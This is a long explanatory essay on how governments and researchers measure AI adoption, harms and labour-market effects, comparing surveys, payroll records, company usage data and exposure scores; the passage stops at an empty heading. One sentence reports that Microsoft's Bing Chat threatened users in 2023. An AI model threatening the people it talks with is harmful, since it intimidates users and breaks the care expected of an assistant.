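# Measuring the spread and harms of AI early enough to inform policy

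## Why collect figures on AI before a policy calls for them?

Governments need regularly collected figures on how far artificial intelligence (AI) has spread and what effects it has had. These figures cover the number of firms and workers who use AI, its effect on jobs, the harm it causes and the concentration of the industry that supplies it. Statistical offices, academic economists, polling firms and AI companies each produce some of them. The field is young, and in 2017 a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine warned that people looking at the data were in many respects "flying blind" about AI and automation. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes enormous progress since then, but also remaining gaps.

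Diffusion is the spread of AI use across firms, workers, tasks and places over time. An indicator is a figure collected repeatedly by a fixed method, so that a change in the figure reflects a change in the world. A baseline is the set of values an indicator had before the change under study began. The publication lag is the time between the period a figure describes and its release. Counts of harm need a denominator, which is the amount of use or the number of people to compare the count with. Fifty reports of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot would be alarming if a thousand people had asked it for medical advice, and much less so if fifty million had.

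### Five ways of finding out

A survey collects answers from a sample of firms or people and scales them up to the whole population. The US Census Bureau, for example, sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) puts the response rate at about 16 percent. An agency that runs a survey can choose its own questions and draw its sample from a register of all employers. But the results depend on what respondents know. When the bureau tested its AI questions, some respondents worked in accounts and didn't know their company's technical plans. The most common difficulty was deciding what counted as AI.

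Administrative data are records that governments and businesses create to run things like payrolls and unemployment insurance, and that statisticians later reuse. They cover far more people than a survey can, without taking up respondents' time. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from unemployment insurance records, is a nearly complete count of American businesses and jobs, but it is published with a lag of about six months, according to the National Academies. These records also weren't designed to study AI. A payroll file can show that a firm cut its junior staff but not whether it uses AI, so researchers have to link the file to another source.

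AI companies hold usage data, which are records of what people and firms do with their models. Goldschlag writes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, that these data would be hard to replicate with surveys. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) adds that a single provider holds data on many countries, whereas traditional labour statistics depend on each government's capacity to collect them. But one company's customers are not a representative sample of the population, and the company decides what outsiders may see.

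An incident report is a record of an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Reports can reveal a new kind of harm before anyone has thought to ask about it in a survey. They cannot by themselves give a rate, because they lack a denominator and many events go unrecorded (under-reporting). For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, found that the criminal use of AI-generated content for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe these cases are remain limited.

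Inspection means that officials examine something for themselves. In its strong form, they have a power of entry, a legal right to go into a workplace and examine people, machines and documents without the owner's consent. Britain's factory inspectors gained this power in the nineteenth century. A milder form is to test products from the outside. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, cite a 2019 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Inspection relies less than the other methods on what the inspected party chooses to report, but it needs skilled staff, who can examine only a limited number of sites or systems.

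### What nobody can collect afterwards

The main argument for starting early is that data on the period before a change are hard to collect afterward. An agency can ask a firm in 2026 what it was doing in 2021, but the people who knew may have left, and the agency can't survey firms that have closed. Goldschlag observes that the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it becomes for the firm to separate the effect of AI from that of its other investments over the same period. Administrative data reduce the problem because researchers can go back to old payroll files, but those files contain only what was recorded at the time.

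The other argument is that official questions take a long time to prepare. Census Bureau standards require staff to test nearly every new question on respondents before using it, and Bonney and colleagues explain that this typically takes two rounds, one to find problems and another to confirm the fixes. The bureau's schedule for its second set of detailed AI questions allowed a year between draft and collection, even though the survey is designed to be fast. The draft questionnaire, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Core with Supplemental AI Content* (2024), is dated December 20, 2024. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), a filing with the White House budget office, records that the office approved the plan on May 29, 2025, and that testing ended on June 20. The bureau scheduled collection for December 2025 and release for early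 2026.

The months around the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in November 2022 show how this delay can leave a gap in the data. The bureau had launched its fast survey in July 2022 with no question on AI. It tested two core AI questions in the summer of 2023, one about current use and one about the next six months. It began asking them when a new version of the survey went out, which *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Expands Scope* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2023) dates to September 11. The best survey for tracking the change was therefore running four months before ChatGPT's release, but it collected no data on AI use in that time. That baseline would have been imperfect, because the survey covered only single-location businesses in its first year. Publishing results took much less time than adding the questions. The bureau finished collecting its first detailed AI supplement in February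 2024, and *Census Bureau Releases Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2024) announced the results on March 28.

The bureau's Annual Business Survey is larger but slower. It had asked about AI before, but in 2024 the most recent comprehensive studies using its data still described 2016 to 2018. Its 2023 edition asked about AI use from 2020 to 2022, and according to Goldschlag the results came out in autumn 2024. Nearly all of that period precedes ChatGPT, so the figures are a reasonable baseline but a poor guide to the economy of 2024. The old figures are also hard to compare directly with newer ones. Bonney and colleagues had to recalculate first, because they counted firms that answered "do not know" and earlier studies had left those firms out.

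### Collingridge's dilemma

An older theoretical argument supports the practical one. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, made it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that early on, when society can still control a technology, it knows too little about the harmful consequences to justify doing so, and that by the time these are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why. A new technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people use it at scale. By then, firms and users have built their plans around it and will defend it.

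Collingridge did not conclude that all control of technology is futile, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also notes, although a strict reading of his dilemma would imply it. His remedies included constantly monitoring for error, making decisions that society can reverse, and keeping a range of technical options so that no single one becomes indispensable. Monitoring is only part of the answer because good figures address the shortage of knowledge but do not reduce dependence on a technology that everyone already relies on.

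*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the tension is real but, in practice, often manageable. For example, industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later. This worked because the cars did harm through known pollutants that officials could observe, and because the environment could tolerate the delay. The article finds control harder where the risk depends on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a diffuse and weakly defined capability. AI seems to fit both descriptions, which suggests that its effects, unlike those of car exhaust, will not have an obvious quantity to measure.

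Bengio and colleagues write that today's policymakers face the same bind, which they call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

### The 2021 proposal and its predictions

Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, started from Collingridge's problem and argued that governments should build a permanent capacity to track AI. They distinguished measurement, which means gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement over time to reveal changes. A one-off audit of bias in facial recognition is measurement, and repeating the tests continuously would make it monitoring. They wanted governments to watch both systems already in use and progress in research, where a sharp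 rise in computing power or published work might give early warning.

Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the objectives and keep the core data in-house, partly to build up expert staff, while contracting out some of the work. They imagined officials learning only what an ordinary customer could, without access to companies' internal information. They suggested small pilot projects, such as tracking the use of AI for economically important tasks, recording concrete cases of harm, following adoption by sector, and monitoring who controls the talent, data and computing power that AI needs.

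They also predicted three things that would happen if governments declined. Governments have since done some of what they asked. The Census Bureau added its questions, and several countries set up institutes to study AI. The predictions can therefore be tested only roughly.

The prediction about harm was that private interests would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy AI that harms third parties, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. Harms have occurred, but there is little evidence of their extent. As for tools, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) checked which of fifteen kinds of rule that would generate evidence, such as model registration and mandatory incident reporting, seven jurisdictions had in February 2025. The European Union had nine in full, and the United Kingdom and the United States had one each, a government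 AI institute. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write it into law. None of this shows that companies exploited the lack of monitoring, which is much harder to establish because it is a claim about motive.

Whittlestone and Clark also expected the gap in knowledge between companies and governments to widen, causing unpleasant surprises and then hurried, ill-informed laws. The gap seems to have widened. Casper and colleagues recall that developers commonly published their code and methods before 2020 but have since become selective about what they share. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but published no report on it. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (Lee, 2026) still lists proprietary and inconsistently logged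 usage data among the main obstacles to research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes another risk, which researchers call information capture, in which regulated companies supply so much technical material that they gain control over the decision.

Examples of hurried AI laws are harder to find. The EU had already proposed its AI regulation when Whittlestone and Clark wrote in 2021, and passed it in 2024. Canada's AI bill failed in committee. California's governor vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that policy must rest on empirical evidence. When information was missing, legislation has stalled at least as often as it has been rushed.

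Whittlestone and Clark's remaining prediction has held up best. They expected others, most likely private companies, to fill the gap with their own measurement schemes. Goldschlag lists an index of AI purchases from the expense-management firm Ramp, studies using ADP payroll records, and usage analyses from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, where Clark works. At the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, several leading developers signed commitments to publish usage reports. Academic economists and central banks have also run surveys. Whittlestone and Clark feared that private schemes would serve narrow commercial interests, but there is stronger evidence for a simpler problem, that a company can stop publishing when it no longer benefits from doing so.

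### The case against measuring early

The most technical objection is that early categories may be the wrong ones. The Census Bureau first asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to cover any business function, and the measured share of firms using AI rose from 10 to 17 percent. Confusion over categories also hampered the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2017 survey of alternative work arrangements. For example, some independent contractors report themselves as ordinary employees. Most of the worked examples in the 2021 proposal itself concern image recognition, with language models a minor theme. A government that had built its monitoring around those examples would have been watching the wrong technology when ChatGPT arrived.

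The pilots on adoption by sector and on AI use in economically important tasks would still be useful now, because they covered what people do with AI rather than a particular technique. That suggests keeping the permanent questions broad and putting anything tied to current technology in a part of the survey that can change. Goldschlag recommends roughly this structure for the annual survey, with a consistent core and periodic supplements. An imperfect baseline can also be corrected later. If an agency has to reword a core question, it can ask both versions for a while so that users can connect the two series.

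Collecting figures early also takes up respondents' time. The Census Bureau estimated that its second AI supplement would take each respondent 20 minutes. About 164,500 businesses answered the first, and if as many answered the second, they would have spent some 55,000 hours on it. Response rates to household and business surveys are already falling, and every added question further strains respondents' goodwill. Large companies told the bureau that they would not even provide contact addresses for their separate locations. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is a far lighter burden than limits on products, and that leading developers have already promised to do much of it. This argument is persuasive for a handful of very large AI companies, but it does not help a small firm that has to fill in a questionnaire. For small firms, the better answer is to reuse administrative data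 wherever they are adequate.

The political objection is more serious, since a call for more data can be a way of doing nothing. Casper and colleagues give examples of this tactic from debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. A doctor urged Congress in 1965 to wait for reasonably positive evidence, and a 1990 paper found climate science too uncertain for drastic action. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Measurement can also distort priorities. Openly prejudiced statements from a language model are easy to count and train away, whereas subtler associations persist and attract less attention.

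Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must document or report. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules, because they produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of broad agreement among AI researchers, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers that would generate evidence.

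The distinction is useful against lobbyists who oppose every rule until the data arrive. It is less useful against a government that sets up reporting and then waits indefinitely for the results, unless that government has decided beforehand which results would make it act. Whittlestone and Clark anticipated a version of this failure, in which a "measurement body" has no connection to the officials who make decisions. They advised beginning with pilots that meet a clear policy need and have identified users inside government.

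## How many firms and workers use AI, and why do the counts disagree?

The adoption rate is the share of firms or workers that report using AI, under a stated definition of use. In June 2026 Goldschlag compared estimates of this rate for American businesses in 2025 and found that they ranged from 9 to 78 percent. Depending on the estimate, AI seems either to have reached only a minority of businesses by then or to have almost finished spreading. The estimates differ in whom the researchers asked, what they counted as use, and whether they gave large firms more weight than small ones.

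| Count | Who is in it | What counts as use | Latest US result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Business Survey | 300,000 to 850,000 sampled firms | Using or testing AI, 2020 to 2022 | About 6 percent of firms |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | 1.2 million sampled firms, in rotation | Use in any business function, past two weeks | 25 percent of firms, late October 2026 |
| Executive survey | Senior executives | Any AI technology, including robotics | 78 percent, weighted by employment, November 2025 |
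| Ramp index | Ramp's business customers | Paying for an AI product | Over half of customers, September 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI at work | 41 percent of workers, November 2025 |
| Gallup | Workers | AI at work, at least sometimes in the year | About 45 percent of workers, late 2025 |
| Pew Research Center | Workers | AI in their job | 21 percent of workers, 2025 |

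### Four ways to count firms

The Annual Business Survey is large but slow, and its questions have changed too often for the answers to show a clear trend. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American Economic Association's Committee on Economic Statistics, lists the questions from each year. The 2018 and 2021 editions covered five technologies, including machine vision and automated guided vehicles. The 2019 and 2023 editions covered AI itself over the previous three years. The 2020 edition covered AI in innovation, and the 2022 edition covered research on AI and the extent of its use in the previous year. Reported use never rose much above 6 percent. In 2021, 4.8 percent of all businesses reported use, compared with 44.2 percent of those with at least 25,000 employees.

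The BTOS trades detail for speed. The bureau divides its 1.2 million firms into panels of about 200,000 and sends each panel a questionnaire every twelve weeks, so a firm answers at most four or five times a year. Results come out within a month. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, counts about 20,000 responses per round at the end of 2025. That is roughly 10 percent of a panel, the bottom of the 10 to 15 percent range that Goldschlag gives for the survey's response rate. Nobody can be sure that the firms that reply resemble those that don't, so the results may be biased. The small number of responses also limits what the bureau can publish. According to Goldschlag, about 28 percent of the state-level figures on AI use are missing because the bureau withholds any that could reveal confidential information about a business.

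The highest estimate comes from a survey of executives. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, working with central banks to encourage replies. They asked about technologies ranging from large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to robotics and autonomous vehicles. On average, 69 percent of firms in the four countries used at least one. In the United States, 78 percent did, and 54 percent used LLMs that generate text. The survey is quick and its questions are easy to change, but its sample is small by official standards and its questions have not gone through the Census Bureau's testing.

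Ramp, the expense-management firm, searches its customers' spending for payments to AI companies, so its count doesn't depend on survey respondents knowing what their firm uses. The share of customers that paid was 6.6 percent at the start of 2023, 26 percent in January 2025 and 48 percent in February 2026. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts it at over half by September 2026. The blog describes this as a share of "all businesses", but the data cover only Ramp's customers, who are not a representative sample. The count also misses free tools and AI features inside other software. These errors may partly cancel, since missing those tools lowers the figure and Ramp's customer mix probably raises it, but no one has measured either effect.

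### One survey, three wordings

The original BTOS question asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Chatbots made that distinction awkward, since a baker who used one only for the accounts would have been right to answer no.

On November 17, 2025, the question's wording changed to "in any of its business functions", which would have let the baker answer yes. A government shutdown interrupted collection between the September reading of about 10 percent and the first reading under the new wording, about 17 percent, so some of the rise could be real growth. But Allen puts growth over the year to September at 3.9 percentage points. At that pace, two months would add less than one point, so nearly all of the rise came from the new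 wording.

The effect varied widely by industry. In professional services, which include law firms and consultancies, the rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47 percent. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, more than doubling from under 5 percent to about 12. A likely reason is that a consultant who drafts a report with AI is producing the service, whereas a factory that uses AI for marketing or payroll is not using it to produce goods. The old question therefore missed the largest share of AI use in industries where office work and production are separate.

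Because the survey question changed, the old and new figures cannot be read as a single trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the BTOS data that appeared to show AI adoption falling among large companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, updated the chart a year later. The share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI was about 12 percent under the old question. Under the new one, it rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to nearly 41 percent in October. The data can establish only that last rise, and joining the two lines would wrongly suggest that use among large firms had more than tripled in about a year.

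The detailed AI supplement that the bureau ran from November 2025 asked separately about fifteen business functions, two of which were producing goods and providing services. Researchers could use the answers about those two to roughly estimate how firms would have answered the old question, although the supplement asked about the last six months instead of the last two weeks.

Under the broader wording, the series grew steadily. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the census data, shows the national rate rising from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The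 BTOS question changed again on October 19, when it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI.

The next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name had no obvious effect on the rate. It may have made more businesses unsure whether they use AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share of unsure businesses at 13.9 percent, up from 10 to 11 percent at the end of 2025, but adds that no one has established a link to the new name. At the same time, the bureau replaced the question's examples, which were mostly techniques, such as machine learning and natural language processing, with ones that are mostly uses, such as forecasting, coding and customer service. Concrete examples might help some respondents recognise AI while the unfamiliar name confuses others, and if these effects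 offset each other, neither would show in the published rate.

The BTOS also asks whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months, which gives policymakers some advance notice. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, summarised by TechInformed, compared these forecasts with actual use. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were.

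### Counting firms or counting their workers

The BTOS counts every firm once, regardless of size. To see how much this matters, suppose an economy has 1,000 firms. Of these, 980 have 10 workers each, and 15 percent of these small firms use AI. The other 20 have 1,000 workers each, and 80 percent of these large firms use it.

That makes 147 small firms and 16 large ones that use AI, or 163 out of 1,000, so the adoption rate is 16.3 percent. But the small firms employ only 1,470 people, while the large ones employ 16,000. Together they employ 17,470 of the economy's 29,800 workers, so 58.6 percent of workers are in firms that use AI. If the last four large firms adopt it too, the share of firms using AI rises only to 16.7 percent, a change that a survey could easily miss, while the share of workers in such firms rises to 72 percent.

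Both figures are correct. The share of firms helps an official see whether small businesses are falling behind, and the share weighted by employment is better for judging how many people AI might affect at work. Neither figure shows how many people use AI themselves. If half the staff in each adopting firm used it, 29.3 percent of workers in the original example would be using AI.

Employment in the real American economy is similarly concentrated in large firms. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms but 56 percent of employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on the BTOS supplement, estimates that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The gap is smaller than in the invented example because far fewer than 80 percent of large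 American firms reported using AI.

Weighting accounts for part of the gap between the BTOS and the executive survey. Goldschlag presents the 78 percent as a share of businesses, but Allen lists it as weighted by employment, so it should be compared with the bureau's 32 percent, not its 18 percent. Allen also argues that the surveys' different samples and higher use among large firms probably explain a considerable share of the difference. The working paper's figure suggests a smaller role, since weighting closes 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78, less than a quarter.

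The execut, survey's long list of technologies explains some of the remaining gap. If only LLMs that generate text count, the executives' figure falls to 54 percent, still 22 points above the bureau's, even though the bureau's question covers every kind of AI. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives have the clearest view of their own firms, which implies that the census form often reaches someone who knows less. Goldschlag doubts that this explains much. An analysis of who fills in the BTOS found that who responds could account for only a modest difference. In small firms the respondent is often the boss, yet only about 18 percent of small firms reported using AI in early 2026.

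Other explanations are harder to test. Allen suggests that after two years of the narrower wording, BTOS respondents may still think the question is about substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The two surveys also differ in who volunteers to answer. About nine in ten sampled firms don't answer the BTOS, and executives who agree to take part in a central bank's survey may be unusual in ways that weighting by size cannot correct.

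International comparisons are also difficult because surveys cover different firms. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, covers only enterprises with at least ten employees. It found that 20 percent of them used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent the year before. The BTOS includes the smallest employers, and about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. The two surveys also use different questions, so the European and American figures are not directly comparable.

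### Asking workers

Workers can report use that their employers don't know about. In 2024, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming added questions to their Real-Time Population Survey about generative AI, which creates text, images and other material in response to prompts. They designed the survey to resemble the government's main household survey of employment, and it drew 2,500 to 5,000 responses in each 2024 wave. By November 2025, 41 percent of the workforce used generative AI at work, up almost 10 points in a year. About 35 percent had used it in the previous week, and 12 percent every day of that week.

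Much of the disagreement among polls comes from how often someone must use AI to be counted as a user. Goldschlag cites a 2025 Gallup figure of 19 percent of workers. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup figure of 40 percent for the same year. The lower figure most likely counts frequent users, and the higher one anyone who has used AI at work at all. Gallup's results for the last quarter of 2025 fit this reading. Nearly 26 percent of workers used AI daily or often during the week, and another 19 percent used it at least sometimes during the year.

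Pew found that the share of workers who use AI in their jobs rose from 16 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2025. It asked people how much of their work they did with AI, with answers from "all" to "none", but asked only those who had heard of AI being used in the workplace. Workers who answer "not much" have used AI, so the rate depends on whether analysts count them as users. In surveys this small, a change of a few points may also be due to chance. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which collects several of these series, shows a general rise but a recent reversal in some workplace figures.

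The worker surveys also conflict with the firm data. If 41 percent of workers use generative AI at work, then at least 41 percent should work for an organisation where someone uses AI, but the bureau's employment-weighted figure is 32 percent. Coverage could explain part of the gap, because household surveys include government employees and people who work for themselves, while the BTOS covers businesses with employees. The rest of the gap suggests that many people use AI in firms that answer "no" or "do not know". Allen thinks this unreported use no longer explains much, because executives now report high rates of use. That may be true of the firms in the executive survey, but it doesn't explain why the worker surveys and the BTOS disagree.

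The bureau seems to have anticipated the problem. In its second supplement, it asked about AI in business functions, then asked separately whether employees had used AI to help with work tasks such as writing emails or summarising documents, and then whether they had used generative AI.

### Sorting conversations into tasks

Surveys are poor at showing what people do with AI, because few respondents can list the tasks they gave a chatbot over six months. The companies that run chatbots have records of the conversations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published studies that match conversations to O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. O\*NET groups the tasks into 2,087 detailed work activities, then into 332 intermediate activities and 41 broad ones.

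Anthropic measures AI use by task. For its first Economic Index in 2025, its researchers used clustering to build a tree of tasks, then had a language model search down the tree for the task that best fit each conversation with Claude, the company's chatbot. Software development and writing made up about half of all use. About 36 percent of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4 percent showed it in at least three-quarters.

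The September 2025 edition, by Appel and colleagues, drew on a million conversations for its geographical analysis. Computing and mathematical tasks were still the largest group, at 36 percent. The researchers classed a conversation as automation if the user handed over a task, with or without feedback along the way, and as augmentation if the user was learning, refining work jointly with Claude or asking it to check something. The share of conversations in which users delegated a whole task rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, 77 percent of use was automation.

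These percentages depend on the model that does the sorting. Anthropic had switched to a newer version of Claude as its classifier, so Appel and colleagues also ran the August 2025 data through the old one. Automation came to 49 percent with the newer version and 45 percent with the older one. The upward trend held with both, but since changing the classifier alone moved the figure by four points, small changes between editions are weak evidence of a real shift.

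Appel and colleagues also compared countries, using an index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 2 percent of working-age people and 6 percent of Claude use would score 3. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.57, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Because the index covers only Claude, a country where people prefer a rival's chatbot would score low even if it used a lot of AI.

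*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), an OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, matched conversations to the 332 intermediate activities, which are coarser than tasks but leave less room for false precision. Writing was the most common work use, and the leading activities included documenting information, making decisions and solving problems, and thinking creatively. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft classified Bing Copilot conversations at the same level of detail, but also estimated how successful each conversation was and how much of the activity it covered. They combined the results into a score for how applicable AI is to each occupation. The most common and successful uses involved creating, processing and communicating information.

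Outsiders could not check these findings against the original conversations, which remain private. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce them with WildChat, a public collection of about 3.2 million exchanges gathered by giving people free access to ChatGPT. They kept the 1.67 million unique conversations in English and had a language model decide which were related to work. About 47 percent were, close to OpenAI's figure for June 2024. For each work-related conversation, one model summarised the user's request, a second found the three O\*NET tasks nearest in meaning, and a third discarded the tasks that did not fit. This left about 668,000 conversations matched to at least one task.

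Like Anthropic, Somerstep and colleagues found that computing, finance, business and the arts were prominent, and that legal work was low for a white-collar field. But they found the most use in the arts, whereas Anthropic had found the most in computing. Only 0.4 percent of their occupations showed AI use in three-quarters of tasks, a tenth of Anthropic's estimate, though the comparison is rough because they had to adjust the threshold for their smaller collection. They also found surprisingly heavy use in protective services, which include policing, because O\*NET lists translation among the tasks there. Asking a chatbot to translate a letter could therefore add to the apparent use of AI in policing.

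As this example suggests, a general weakness of the method is that the software identifies the task but not the person doing it. A student who asks for help with a program looks much like a professional programmer, and there may be nothing in O\*NET or the conversation to tell them apart.

One company's usage data also cannot show how many people use AI, because it leaves out people who use only a rival's product or none. A change in who the customers are can look like a change in how people use AI. According to the FRED Blog, Anthropic's growth among Ramp's customers accelerated sharply in early 2026, until more of them paid for its products than for those of any other provider Ramp tracks. If many of the newcomers were ordinary offices, the mix of tasks on Claude would shift even if existing users changed nothing. A task's share of conversations can also fall while its use grows. Business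 and financial tasks fell from 6 to 3 percent of Claude conversations between the first index and August 2025, but if total use more than doubled in that time, the number of such conversations still rose.

Despite these limits, the studies provide detail that the surveys lack, and researchers have begun to combine the studies' data with payroll records to look for effects on employment. The Stanford lab, for instance, groups occupations by Anthropic's measure of automation.

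### From whether to how much

An adoption rate becomes less informative as it nears 100 percent. In the invented economy, once all 1,000 firms use AI, both rates stay at 100 percent even if the firms go on to use it much more. Real economies may be getting close to that point by the executives' measure. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms across the four countries already used AI and that 75 percent expected to within three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and they expected it to affect their firms much more in the next three years than it had in the last three. If they are right, most of the change will happen in firms that the surveys already count as users.

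The BTOS figure, at about 25 percent, has more room to rise, but it too counts a shop that used a chatbot once in two weeks the same as an insurer that handles every claim with AI. Some surveys are designed to measure intensity, meaning how much a firm or worker uses AI. In the American part of the executive survey, 35 percent of respondents reported using AI for up to an hour a week and 29 percent for between one and five hours. But people remember their hours imperfectly, and the hours they report don't include AI that runs in the background.

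The proposed Generative AI Intensity Index would instead use AI companies' own figures for how much their models are used. New, Meyjes and Carson of the policy group SeedAI called for such an index in 2025, and the economists Makridis and Brynjolfsson developed the idea in Brookings' *Counting AI* (2026). AI companies already measure their models' work, often in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The index would convert each company's figures, including those for images, into a common unit called a normalised token equivalent. The companies would total the figures by industry and region and remove anything that identified a customer before sharing them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology could set the rules for counting.

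Makridis and Brynjolfsson would combine these readings with surveys such as Gallup's and the BTOS in a single index. The meters measure how much AI people use and can be read at any time, but they don't show how many people use it or how many could. Surveys provide those counts, but several weeks or months late. The index would work somewhat like the Atlanta Fed's estimate of economic growth, which is updated as new data arrive. Officials could then see whether a rise in use came from new users or from existing users doing more. The two have different implications for training programmes and electricity supply.

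Goldschlag supports standard usage measures but thinks AI companies are unlikely to have the information to assign their customers to industries. Official industry codes apply to individual workplaces, while an AI contract may cover a whole corporation with a bank, a call centre and a warehouse. He proposes that AI companies share customer information with statistical agencies, which could match it to their own business registers.

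The unit is also a problem. A model that reasons at length before it answers may use many times more tokens than a simpler one for the same job, and a more efficient model may use fewer. The index could therefore rise or fall while the work done with AI stayed the same, unless statisticians kept revising the conversion. It would also miss firms that run downloaded models on their own machines, since no provider meters that use. If more firms did so, the index would show them using less AI, and statisticians could detect the error only with a survey.

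## Can existing data show AI's effect on jobs in time to act?

Payroll records can show within weeks that employment is falling among young workers in jobs that AI could partly do, but not how much of the fall AI caused, which economists disagree about. Adoption rates help little, because a firm that starts using AI may go on to employ fewer people, more people or the same number. Most researchers therefore estimate which occupations AI could affect and check whether employment in them has changed.

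### Scoring occupations

Occupational exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or change. Researchers usually take each occupation's list of tasks from O\*NET and rate how well AI can perform each one. If an occupation had ten equally important tasks and AI could do six, it might score 0.6. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed. Home health aides score low on most measures because their work is physical and depends on personal contact.

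The researchers then rank occupations by score, divide them into groups (often fifths), and match the groups to employment records. Matching takes some work because employers' job titles don't follow the official occupation codes and some records have no title. Finally, they choose a date, usually the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compare how employment has changed since then in the more and less exposed groups.

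This comparison uses the less exposed workers to estimate what would have happened to the more exposed workers without AI. That is reasonable only if nothing else affected the two groups differently, and most disputes over these studies are about whether something else did.

A high exposure score also doesn't mean jobs will disappear. If AI lets an accountant handle twice as many clients, the firm may need half as many accountants, or it may cut its prices and attract enough new clients to need more accountants. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that its exposure measures leave out this response from customers.

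In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), with its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. According to TechInformed, the bureau combined five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do by comparing its capabilities with the tasks or abilities that occupations require. The other two record what people have done with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The bureau sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

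The categories are relative, so if AI improved equally at every occupation's tasks, no occupation would change category. That makes them useful for deciding which workers to watch, but not for tracking how much more work AI can do over time. An official list also makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever measure gives the most striking result.

### The payroll study

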